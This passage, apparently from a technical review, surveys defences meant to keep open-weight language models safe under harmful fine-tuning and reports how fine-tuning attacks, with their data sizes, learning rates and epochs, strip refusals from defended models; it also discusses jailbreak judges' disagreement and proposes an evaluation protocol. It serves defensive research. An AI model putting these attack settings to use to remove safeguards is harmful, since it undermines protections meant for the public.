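| Coupling | L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ; D_h, D_c) | SEAM, SDD |

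Training with the robust-region loss means finding the most damaging change δ within a limited set Δ and training the model to behave well despite it. Vaccine applies the changes to the model's activations while training it on refusals. VAA applies them to the weights and emphasizes whichever group of safety examples the model handles worse. LoX aims for a similar region without further training, by strengthening the main directions in which the original safety training moved the weights.

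Information removal raises the harmful loss and adds a term, R_purge, that removes useful structure from the activations on harmful inputs. RepNoise does this by pushing those activations towards random noise. The aim is to leave little structure that an attacker's gradient updates can use.

A look-ahead defence simulates an attack during its own training and applies a penalty R to the resulting weights θ′. In Booster, the simulated attack is one step, and the penalty is the amount by which that step lowers the harmful loss. If the step has length *a* and follows the harmful gradient, the fall is about

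L_h(θ) − L_h(θ′) ≈ *a*‖∇L_h(θ)‖.

So, to first order, Booster trains the model to have a small harmful gradient at the released weights. CTRAP, from a team led by the same researcher as SafeGrad, also simulates one step. It trains the model to answer ordinary dialogue with a fixed error token once that step has been taken.

Coupling methods are designed to make a model lose useful abilities as it learns harmful behaviour. SEAM trains the model so that its gradients on harmful and ordinary data point in opposite directions, which means a step towards harmful answers makes ordinary ones worse. SDD trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, so that undoing this training should also damage its ability to follow instructions.

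The templates overlap somewhat. The survey's tables list AntiDote in the robust-region group, but its discussion also uses AntiDote as an example of look-ahead. Zloczower and colleagues stress that all four losses prepare the model for a limited attack, and that nothing enforces the protection after release. Suppose a defence protects against any change in the weights up to distance 1, and an attacker's training moves them 0.001 per step in a constant direction. The protection then covers 1,000 steps. Similarly, Booster's gradient is small at one point but may be much larger some distance away.

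This is a good reason to doubt such defences, but it doesn't prove that they must all fail. The protected region could be so large that leaving it takes more training than an attacker can afford, or the model could lose its abilities before it leaves the region.

### Three epochs of harmful training

To test the argument, Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the defences (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) to four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They did not test the information-removal template. They then fine-tuned each defended model, and an undefended copy, on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs at each of three learning rates, which made 72 defended runs.

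Each model's harmfulness and capability were measured at 21 points in its run. Harmfulness was the average grade from the StrongREJECT judge on 1,000 held-out prompts. Grades range from 0 to 1 according to how useful the answer is for the harmful request. Capability was the average accuracy on 600 questions from four general tests.

Harmfulness was higher at the end than at the start in all 72 runs. The rise averaged 0.372 and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, the defences made practically no difference to harmfulness after three epochs. The six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528.

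The count of 72 out of 72 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a rise of 0.022 counts as much as one of 0.520, and a model that starts near zero has little room to improve. The comparison with undefended models is more informative. In most runs, the defended model became harmful during the first epoch, over the same stretch of training as the undefended one. Many of these defences therefore delayed the harm very little, even though the paper mainly argues about training that continues past the point where the defences were designed to work.

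An attacker needs a model that is still useful, and some defences did better by that standard. These runs at the highest learning rate show the range of outcomes:

| Model and defence | Harmfulness | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat with Vaccine | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | Rose from 0.451 to 0.537 |
| Zephyr-7B with CTRAP | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | Fell from 0.574 to 0.501 |
| Qwen3-8B with VAA | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | Fell from 0.455 to 0.255 |
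| Zephyr-7B with VAA | Never exceeded 0.069 | Fell from 0.425 to 0.378 |

The attack on Vaccine produced a more harmful and more capable model. CTRAP is supposed to make harmful training destroy a model's abilities, but Zephyr lost only some of them. VAA did make Qwen3 nearly useless, with a score close to the roughly 0.25 that random guessing gets on four-option questions.

VAA on Zephyr is the clearest exception to the general failure, because harmfulness stayed low at all three learning rates. But VAA had already lowered the model's capability score from 0.664 to 0.425 before the attack began. Random guessing would score 0.25, so the model had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. A developer would probably not want to release that model, and the result doesn't show whether VAA could protect a more capable version.

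Zloczower and colleagues deliberately kept the attack simple, using the same data and objective for every defence rather than tailoring the training to each, so a determined attacker might do better. In other respects, the test may be unfair to the defences. SAM-unlearning's developers built it to remove dangerous biological knowledge, and Zloczower and colleagues adapted it to harmful requests in general. They selected the settings for four of the defences using a measure of safety and capability, but used the final versions of Booster and CTRAP. Each run used a single random seed, which makes small differences between defences hard to interpret.

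### A model that breaks under attack

The most encouraging results for resistant weights come from SEAM, which Zloczower and colleagues did not retest. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes the method, which adds the cosine similarity of the harmful and ordinary gradients to the training loss. Lowering this term pushes the two gradients towards opposite directions. Unlike gradient surgery, which removes conflicts between gradients, SEAM deliberately creates one that is still in the weights when an attacker starts fine-tuning.

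The loss also includes a term that raises the loss on harmful data and another that trains refusals. When Wang and colleagues left out the gradient term, attacks no longer damaged the model's general abilities much, so the deliberate conflict seems to cause the self-destruction.

They tried eleven attack settings on a defended Llama-2-7B, varying the amount of harmful data, the training method, the optimiser and the learning rate. Their harmfulness score is the average output of a classifier for harmful answers, expressed as a percentage, and their general score is the average accuracy on four standard tests. They counted an attack as successful if harmfulness exceeded 10% while the general score stayed above 30%. None succeeded, because the weaker attacks left the model fairly safe and the strongest brought its general score below 30%.

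In another test, they built SEAM with seven categories of harm and attacked it with examples from the other categories. Under the weakest attack, harmfulness reached 11.7% and the general score was 49.7%, so the attack narrowly succeeded by the criterion used for the eleven main attacks. The undefended model reached 27.1% under the same attack, so SEAM still prevented most of the damage. Stronger attacks reduced SEAM's harmfulness to zero, but the model's general score also fell, to 26.6% in the most extreme case.

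SEAM also did well when the later data was mostly or wholly harmless. When 20% of the examples were harmful and the rest were everyday instructions, harmfulness was 9.5%, compared with 76.6% without the defence, and the SEAM model's general ability was intact. A separate test may be more relevant to developers who mean no harm. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the SEAM model and an undefended model on 2,000 harmless prompts about sensitive subjects. Afterwards, the SEAM model refused 98% of unsafe test prompts and wrongly refused 8% of safe ones, compared with 90% and 14% for the undefended model.

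Wang and colleagues' standard attack presented 1,000 harmful examples to the model, counting repeats, whereas each of Zloczower and colleagues' runs presented 27,000. Some of Wang and colleagues' other attacks used 10,000 different examples. They also tried attacks that add an ordinary task to preserve the model's abilities, and report that SEAM held up, but they list attacks designed to make the model harmful without reducing its capability as a subject for future work. Until another group runs longer and more varied tests, SEAM is only a promising exception to the pattern in *A Few Steps Further*.

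### When the random seed changes the verdict

Results like these can change with details unrelated to the strength of an attack. RepNoise and TAR are the best-documented cases. *Representation Noising* (2024), which introduced RepNoise, reported almost no loss of general ability. The MMLU score, for example, fell from 0.46 to 0.45. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) trained TAR against simulated fine-tuning attacks in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and claimed that adversaries could not remove its safeguards even after hundreds of steps.

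*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-examined such claims. According to Zloczower and colleagues' summary of its findings on RepNoise and TAR, repeating an attack with different random seeds could overturn the original conclusions. So could changing the implementation of the training code, the learning-rate schedule, the prompt template (the fixed text around a user's request) or the fine-tuning data.

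These changes take no special skill to make. Someone who downloads a model will normally use their own training code, template and data, and has no reason to copy the developer's. A safeguard that works only with one combination of these may therefore fail even when nobody is trying to remove it.

A later rerun shows how large the effect of the seed can be. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares RepNoise with another defence, BECON, under two attack settings. Each figure is a harmful score, where lower is safer:

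| Attack setting and defence | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 epochs, RepNoise | 15.74 | 44.35 | 36.91 | 32.33 |
| 20 epochs, BECON | 27.47 | 24.61 | 24.57 | 25.55 |
| Changed learning rate, RepNoise | 9.63 | 46.21 | 42.20 | 32.68 |
| Changed learning rate, BECON | 34.33 | 33.05 | 32.90 | 33.43 |

RepNoise looks much safer than BECON in both settings with only the first seed, but worse in both with either of the other two. On average, BECON is better over 20 epochs, and the two are about level at the changed learning rate. BECON's scores hardly vary between seeds, so the instability comes from how RepNoise responds to the attack.

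Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed TAR, drew a more hopeful conclusion from their own tests. They describe TAR as the first method to withstand the rigorous attacks they considered, and they argue that progress on tamper resistance is possible.

Qi and colleagues caution against relying too heavily on such safeguards in their current state, though they do not argue that durable protection is impossible. They advise other researchers to limit claims to well-defined threats they have tested rigorously. A claim about RepNoise limited to one seed and one training program would have been accurate but of little use to a developer deciding whether to publish a model.

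### What carries over to projection

Both studies test defences that developers apply before release, and neither tests SPF or SafeGrad. Their results don't cast doubt on projection during a protected run, because the attacker in all 72 of Zloczower and colleagues' defended runs trained with an ordinary optimiser, whereas with projection the provider's optimiser corrects each step. Slow drift caused by curvature, or damage to safety behaviour on requests that the safety loss doesn't cover, would be a separate problem.

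Existing results suggest that protection is unlikely to last through later unprotected training. Defences designed to make a model's weights resist such training have mostly failed, and projection's loss has no term that prepares the model for a future attack. It would be surprising if a protected run on film reviews or mathematics produced more durable refusals than training designed for that purpose.

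Low harmfulness before a fine-tuning run is poor evidence that protection will last through it. SPF sometimes leaves a model safer than it was originally, as it did with Mistral after training on mathematics, and a later run would then start from a safer model. But with Vaccine, Llama-2 began at a harmfulness of only 0.013 and still ended at 0.393. A model can be nearly certain to refuse before an attack even if its refusals depend on weights that the attack changes easily.

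Later fine-tuning on harmless data is a milder test, but nobody seems to have tried it on a model whose safety loss was protected during earlier fine-tuning. An extra margin of safety from that protection might last through a short harmless run even if it would not survive thousands of harmful examples. SEAM's results show that a defence can help in this situation, but SEAM trains for resistance directly, so we can't tell from them how much an ordinary SafeGrad or SPF run would help.

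The seed results apply more directly, because they are a reason for caution about experiments in general. Yi and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues mostly report one figure per setting, without showing how much it would vary between seeds. SafeGrad's low scores recur across several harmful ratios, tasks and models, so a lucky seed is unlikely to explain them all, though it could still explain some of the smaller differences between methods.

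A fine-tuning service can avoid much of the problem by keeping the weights and applying protection to every job, but it then has to watch for small declines in safety that accumulate. If each job lowered the probability of refusing a certain request by a relative 2%, ten successive jobs would reduce it from 0.99 to about 0.81. If the provider uses the latest model as the reference for SafeGrad's KL loss each time, every job starts with a loss of zero, and the loss doesn't measure the earlier damage. Comparing every version with the original safety-trained model would measure the accumulated change, at least on the protected prompts.

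## What test would show that behaviour was protected?

The most direct test would record the protected loss and the model's behaviour throughout a fine-tuning run and check whether they move together. Yi and colleagues plotted gradient similarity and harmful scores over a SafeGrad run, and Zhang and colleagues plotted attack success over SPF runs, but neither group showed the protected loss alongside these results. Anyone running this test must first choose how to measure behaviour, because the common measures count different things.

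### What each instrument counts

| Instrument | What it examines | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal likelihood | The probability of a fixed refusal (the model writes no answer) | The probability falls |
| Keyword matching | The wording of the answer, often just its opening | The answer contains no listed refusal phrase |
| Llama Guard 3 | The content of the answer | The classifier flags it as unsafe |
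| HarmBench classifier | The answer and a description of a harmful behaviour | The answer is an example of that behaviour |
| GPT-4 scoring, 1 to 5 | The answer and a written policy | The grade rises as the answer comes closer to fulfilling the request |
| StrongREJECT, 0 to 1 | The request and the answer | The answer is not a refusal, and is specific and convincing |

On the GPT-4 scale that Zhang and colleagues use, a refusal gets a 1, and a warning or some general information gets a 2. An answer with prohibited content gets a 4 if it doesn't directly fulfil the request and a 5 if it fulfils it completely. StrongREJECT gives every refusal a zero and grades only the remaining answers for quality.

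Suppose a user asks for a phishing email and the model replies, "Sure! Dear customer, please contact us." Keyword matching counts this as a successful attack because the reply contains no refusal phrase. StrongREJECT would probably score it close to zero, because the email is too vague to be useful for phishing. *PandaGuard* (2025), a systematic evaluation of jailbreaks, found that a rule based mainly on refusal phrases gave higher attack success rates than language-model judges did, across all categories of harm, defences and attacks.

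Classifiers that look for harmful content have a different weakness. Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that an answer can contain toxic language without helping the user, and that a harmful answer can use neutral language.

These differences make it unreliable to rank methods by scores from different papers. SafeGrad's harmful score averaged 4.02 on Gemma, and SPF's attack success rate on Llama after harmful fine-tuning was 1.9%. These figures don't show which method is safer, because they come from different judges, test prompts, models and fine-tuning data. An average grade is even harder to compare with a rate. A mean StrongREJECT score of 0.04 could come from 4% of answers scoring 1 or from 40% scoring 0.1, with the rest scoring 0.

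Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out two conditions that together justify comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and they must do so accurately. The first condition fails if one paper gives the attacker a single try per prompt and another counts the best of several. The rates can be inaccurate even when both papers use the same judge.

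A judge's errors can make two models look different even when they are equally safe by the standard the judge is meant to apply. Suppose each model gives harmful answers to 10% of requests, and the judge catches 90% of those answers. The first model's safe answers are flat refusals, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of them. The second model's safe answers offer cautious general guidance, and the judge wrongly flags 10% of them. The measured rates of harmful answers are then 9.9% for the first model and 18% for the second.

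### How much judges disagree

Mu tested six automated judges against human labels on two datasets. The first had 400 requests and answers, including refusals. StrongREJECT agreed with people on 89.5% of these and the HarmBench classifier on 88.3%. The best judge, JADES, which breaks each request into smaller questions, agreed on 92.3%. The second dataset left out refusals and had 330 harder cases, of which people judged 73 to be successful attacks. JailbreakBench's judge agreed with people on 85.5% of these cases, compared with 78% for a judge that called every attack a failure. People agreed with only 64.7% of the successes that JailbreakBench's judge reported.

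These figures are a useful guide but don't settle the ranking. Mu's study is a single-author preprint, and the developers of JADES created the first dataset. Mu also ran StrongREJECT with a general-purpose model as the judge, whereas Zloczower and colleagues used its specially trained scorer.

A judge's errors matter most when attack success is low. JADES wrongly counted 5.8% of the failed attacks in the first dataset as successes. At that error rate, a model that resisted every attack would still have a measured attack success rate of 5.8%, which is higher than SafeGrad's average. The error rate is probably lower for plain refusals, but judge errors could still explain a difference between 2% and 4%.

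*Escaping Alignment* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreak attempts, gives a more extreme example. It used two judges to score the same 12 million answers from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The attack success rate was 4.4% under one judge and 0.3% under the HarmBench classifier, and only 0.12% of answers counted as successes under both. The first judge therefore rejected more than half of the successes that HarmBench counted, so the two judges differed in more than strictness.

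Comparisons within one study can be more robust. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), an evaluation of a guardrail, four judges rescored the same stored answers. The judges produced different attack success rates but agreed on the direction of the main effect. They disagreed most about answers that reproduced the structure of an attack without its harmful content. *ShallowDefend* (2026) also found only moderate correlations between judges, and it reports results from several of them.

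### Sampling error and random seeds

Even if the judge makes no errors, the measured rate is uncertain because the test uses only a sample of possible requests. For a rate *p* measured on *n* independent prompts, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of *p*. For a rate of 4% on 1,000 prompts, the interval is 4% plus or minus about 1.2 percentage points.

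The formula breaks down when there are no failures, because it gives an error of zero. Instead, we can ask how high the true rate could be before a clean result became unlikely. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% at a true rate of about 3/*n*:

| Harmful answers | True rates compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 40 of 1,000 | 2.8% to 5.2% |
| 0 of 330 | Up to 0.9% |
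| 0 of 300 | Up to 1.0% |
| 0 of 30 | Up to 9.5% |

SPF's rates of 0.0% on the 330 HEx-PHI instructions are therefore good evidence of a low overall rate, but much weaker evidence about any one category of harm, which has only about 30 instructions. Comparing two models takes more data. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing true rates of 2% and 4%, a researcher needs about 1,140 prompts per model, or somewhat fewer if both models answer the same prompts.

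Testing on more prompts does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from differences between training runs. The ranges above describe one finished model, and a second run with another random seed produces a different model. RepNoise's harmful scores in the three-seed rerun averaged 32, with a 95% interval of about 37 points either way, so the average is almost useless for predicting the score of a fourth run.

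### Low scores for the wrong reason

A model can also get a low harmful score because it refuses too much or because it has become less capable. Other tests can tell these cases apart:

| Condition of the model | Harmful requests | Harmless requests that look harmful | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well protected | Refuses | Answers | Performs as before |
| Refuses too much | Refuses | Refuses | May perform as before |
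| Less capable | Gives poor answers | Gives poor answers | Performs worse |

XSTest and similar tests measure over-refusal with questions that sound dangerous but aren't, such as how to kill a computer process. Neither Yi and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report such a test, so over-refusal could explain some of their low scores.

The evidence on capability is better. After SPF training on mathematics, Mistral scored 62.8% on MMLU, the same as after plain fine-tuning and slightly above its original 61.5%, so a general loss of ability can't explain its low attack success rate. For SafeGrad, Yi and colleagues measured only accuracy on the customer's task. The model trained with SafeGrad scored 66.2% on mathematics problems, compared with 60.0% after plain fine-tuning, which makes a severe loss of ability unlikely. The film-review task is a weaker check, because a model could label reviews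 correctly and still be useless for anything else.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of low capability being mistaken for safety. Before any tampering, the base version of Mistral-7B scored 0.31 on StrongREJECT, where higher scores mean more harmful answers, and the chat version scored 0.64. The researchers read samples of the answers and concluded that the base model probably scored lower because it followed instructions poorly. Capability tests can also mislead. A model defended with TAR scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with about 45% for the undefended model, but eight percentage points of that gap came from answers in the wrong format.

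### A protocol

The test should compare several ways of arriving at the same protected loss. If the loss tracks behaviour, models with equal losses should behave alike, however they got there. A researcher could start from one chat model and train four groups of models on the same task data:

- **Undefended:** plain fine-tuning, to show how much damage there is to prevent.
- **Projection:** SafeGrad or SPF.
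- **Penalty:** plain fine-tuning plus a fixed multiple of the safety loss, with the multiple chosen so that the run ends at the same protected loss as projection.
- **Repair:** plain fine-tuning, followed by training on the protected set alone until its loss matches that of the projection run.

The repair group is the hardest test for the loss. A model might memorise its protected refusals and still answer other harmful requests, much as the colour-naming model memorised its repair examples. Memorisation would be especially easy with SPF's single example. The original chat model provides a baseline for all four groups.

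The researcher should repeat the experiment with harmless data and with partly harmful data, using at least five seeds per group. If the method protects more than one example, the seed should also change which examples go into the protected set, because the result might depend on a lucky choice.

Zloczower and colleagues' 21 checkpoints, spaced more closely early in training, are a good model for the measurements. At each one, the researcher records the average protected loss and the highest loss on any single prompt, since an average can hide one lost refusal. The same checkpoint then answers about 1,000 prompts from each of these sets:

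- **New prompts from the same source** as the protected set.
- **Unseen categories:** for example, fraud and malware, with no protected examples from either.
- **Unseen sources:** benchmarks from other research groups, after a check for near-duplicates.
- **Jailbreaks:** a fixed collection, including answers that already have a harmful opening.

The researcher should test for over-refusal and general ability at the same checkpoints. After each run, the researcher should also tune new jailbreaks to the finished model, using the same amount of compute for every model.

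Two automated judges with different definitions of harm should score every answer. People should then check a random sample of each method's answers, without knowing which method produced them, because the judges' error rates may differ between methods. Publishing the answers, with suitable restrictions on dangerous content, would let others rescore them.

With four groups, five seeds, 21 checkpoints and 4,000 prompts, this test would require 1.68 million answers for each dataset. Using the full prompt sets only at the first and last checkpoints, and 200 prompts per set at the others, would reduce this to under half a million.

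Finally, the researcher fine-tunes the finished models again with an ordinary optimiser and no protection, once on harmless data and once on harmful data. The original chat model gets the same training. The researcher measures attack success at regular intervals during training to see whether protection in the first run delayed the damage.

### Which results would count for or against the loss

| Result | What it would mean |
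|---|---|
| Groups with equal protected loss have about equal attack success on every test set | The loss tracks behaviour in these conditions |
| Groups with equal protected loss have different attack success | The loss alone does not determine behaviour |
| The loss is steady, but attack success rises only in unseen categories or on jailbreaks | The loss tracks a narrower behaviour than intended |
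| The loss rises, but attack success does not | The loss may be responding to harmless changes in wording |
| Attack success and answers to harmless lookalikes both fall | The model is refusing too much |
| Attack success barely rises without a defence | The experiment cannot test protection |

A method can protect behaviour even if its loss doesn't reliably track that behaviour. Suppose projection keeps attack success at 3%, but the repaired models reach the same loss with attack success at 40%. Projection has worked, but a developer who saw only the loss could not tell the projected model from the repaired ones. Good results for SafeGrad or SPF alone therefore can't show whether the loss tracks behaviour.

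The researcher should define "about equal" before the experiment starts. A margin of three percentage points would be reasonable for rates near 5%, because sampling error in the difference between two models on 1,000 prompts is about 1.9 points either way. The whole confidence interval for the difference, including variation between seeds, should fall within the margin. A statistically insignificant difference isn't enough, since an experiment with too few prompts or seeds can easily fail to detect a large difference.

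A correlation within one run is also weak evidence, because two quantities that both rise during training will correlate even if they are unrelated. A more convincing test would be to estimate the relationship between loss and attack success from the undefended and penalty groups, then use it to predict attack success in the projection and repair groups.

The second fine-tuning run should be judged separately from the first. If protected models stop refusing harmful requests as quickly as the original model does, the protection isn't durable, but the safety loss may still have tracked behaviour during the first run. If the safety loss also predicts durability, models that start the second run with a lower loss should take longer to become harmful.

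### What TamperBench covers

TamperBench provides much of the software for the second run. It applies nine kinds of tampering to open models, including harmless and harmful fine-tuning, and measures harm and capability afterwards. For each combination of model and attack, Hossain and colleagues tried 40 training settings. They kept the setting with the highest harm score on StrongREJECT among those that lowered the model's capability score on MMLU-Pro by no more than 10% of its original value. Without that limit, the search can favour settings that severely reduce capability. Under one attack, Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%.

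All 21 models tested, including five with added defences, reached a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 under at least one attack. Preliminary tests on two larger models gave similar results, with scores of up to 0.88 for Qwen3-32B and 0.93 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

Whether a defence passes can depend on how strong the attack is. Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster against a weak attack of at most 64 steps with 2% harmful data, and it lowered Qwen3-8B's score under that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, every version of the defences they tuned still scored at least 0.82.

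TamperBench covers other parts of the protocol less well. It includes four safety tests, but its main results use only StrongREJECT. Increases in StrongREJECT scores had correlations of 0.54 to 0.71 with increases on the other three tests, so the choice of test could change some conclusions. The main capability check uses 560 questions. For a model that scores 45%, the sampling error is about plus or minus four points, nearly as large as the permitted drop of 4.5 points. Asking the same questions before and after reduces this error.

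A search over 40 training settings still needs several seeds, because the worst case is the highest of 40 noisy scores, which tends to be too high. If all 40 settings were equally harmful and the scores had a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest score would typically be about 0.04 above the true value. For harmless fine-tuning, the worst setting may also differ from what an ordinary developer would use.

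The defences built into TamperBench all act before fine-tuning, so they don't include SafeGrad or SPF. The benchmark doesn't record a protected loss, and its listed tests don't include over-refusal. But it accepts any saved model in a standard format, so a researcher could fine-tune a model with SafeGrad or SPF, then run TamperBench on it and on the original chat model. That would supply the missing durability test without new benchmark software.
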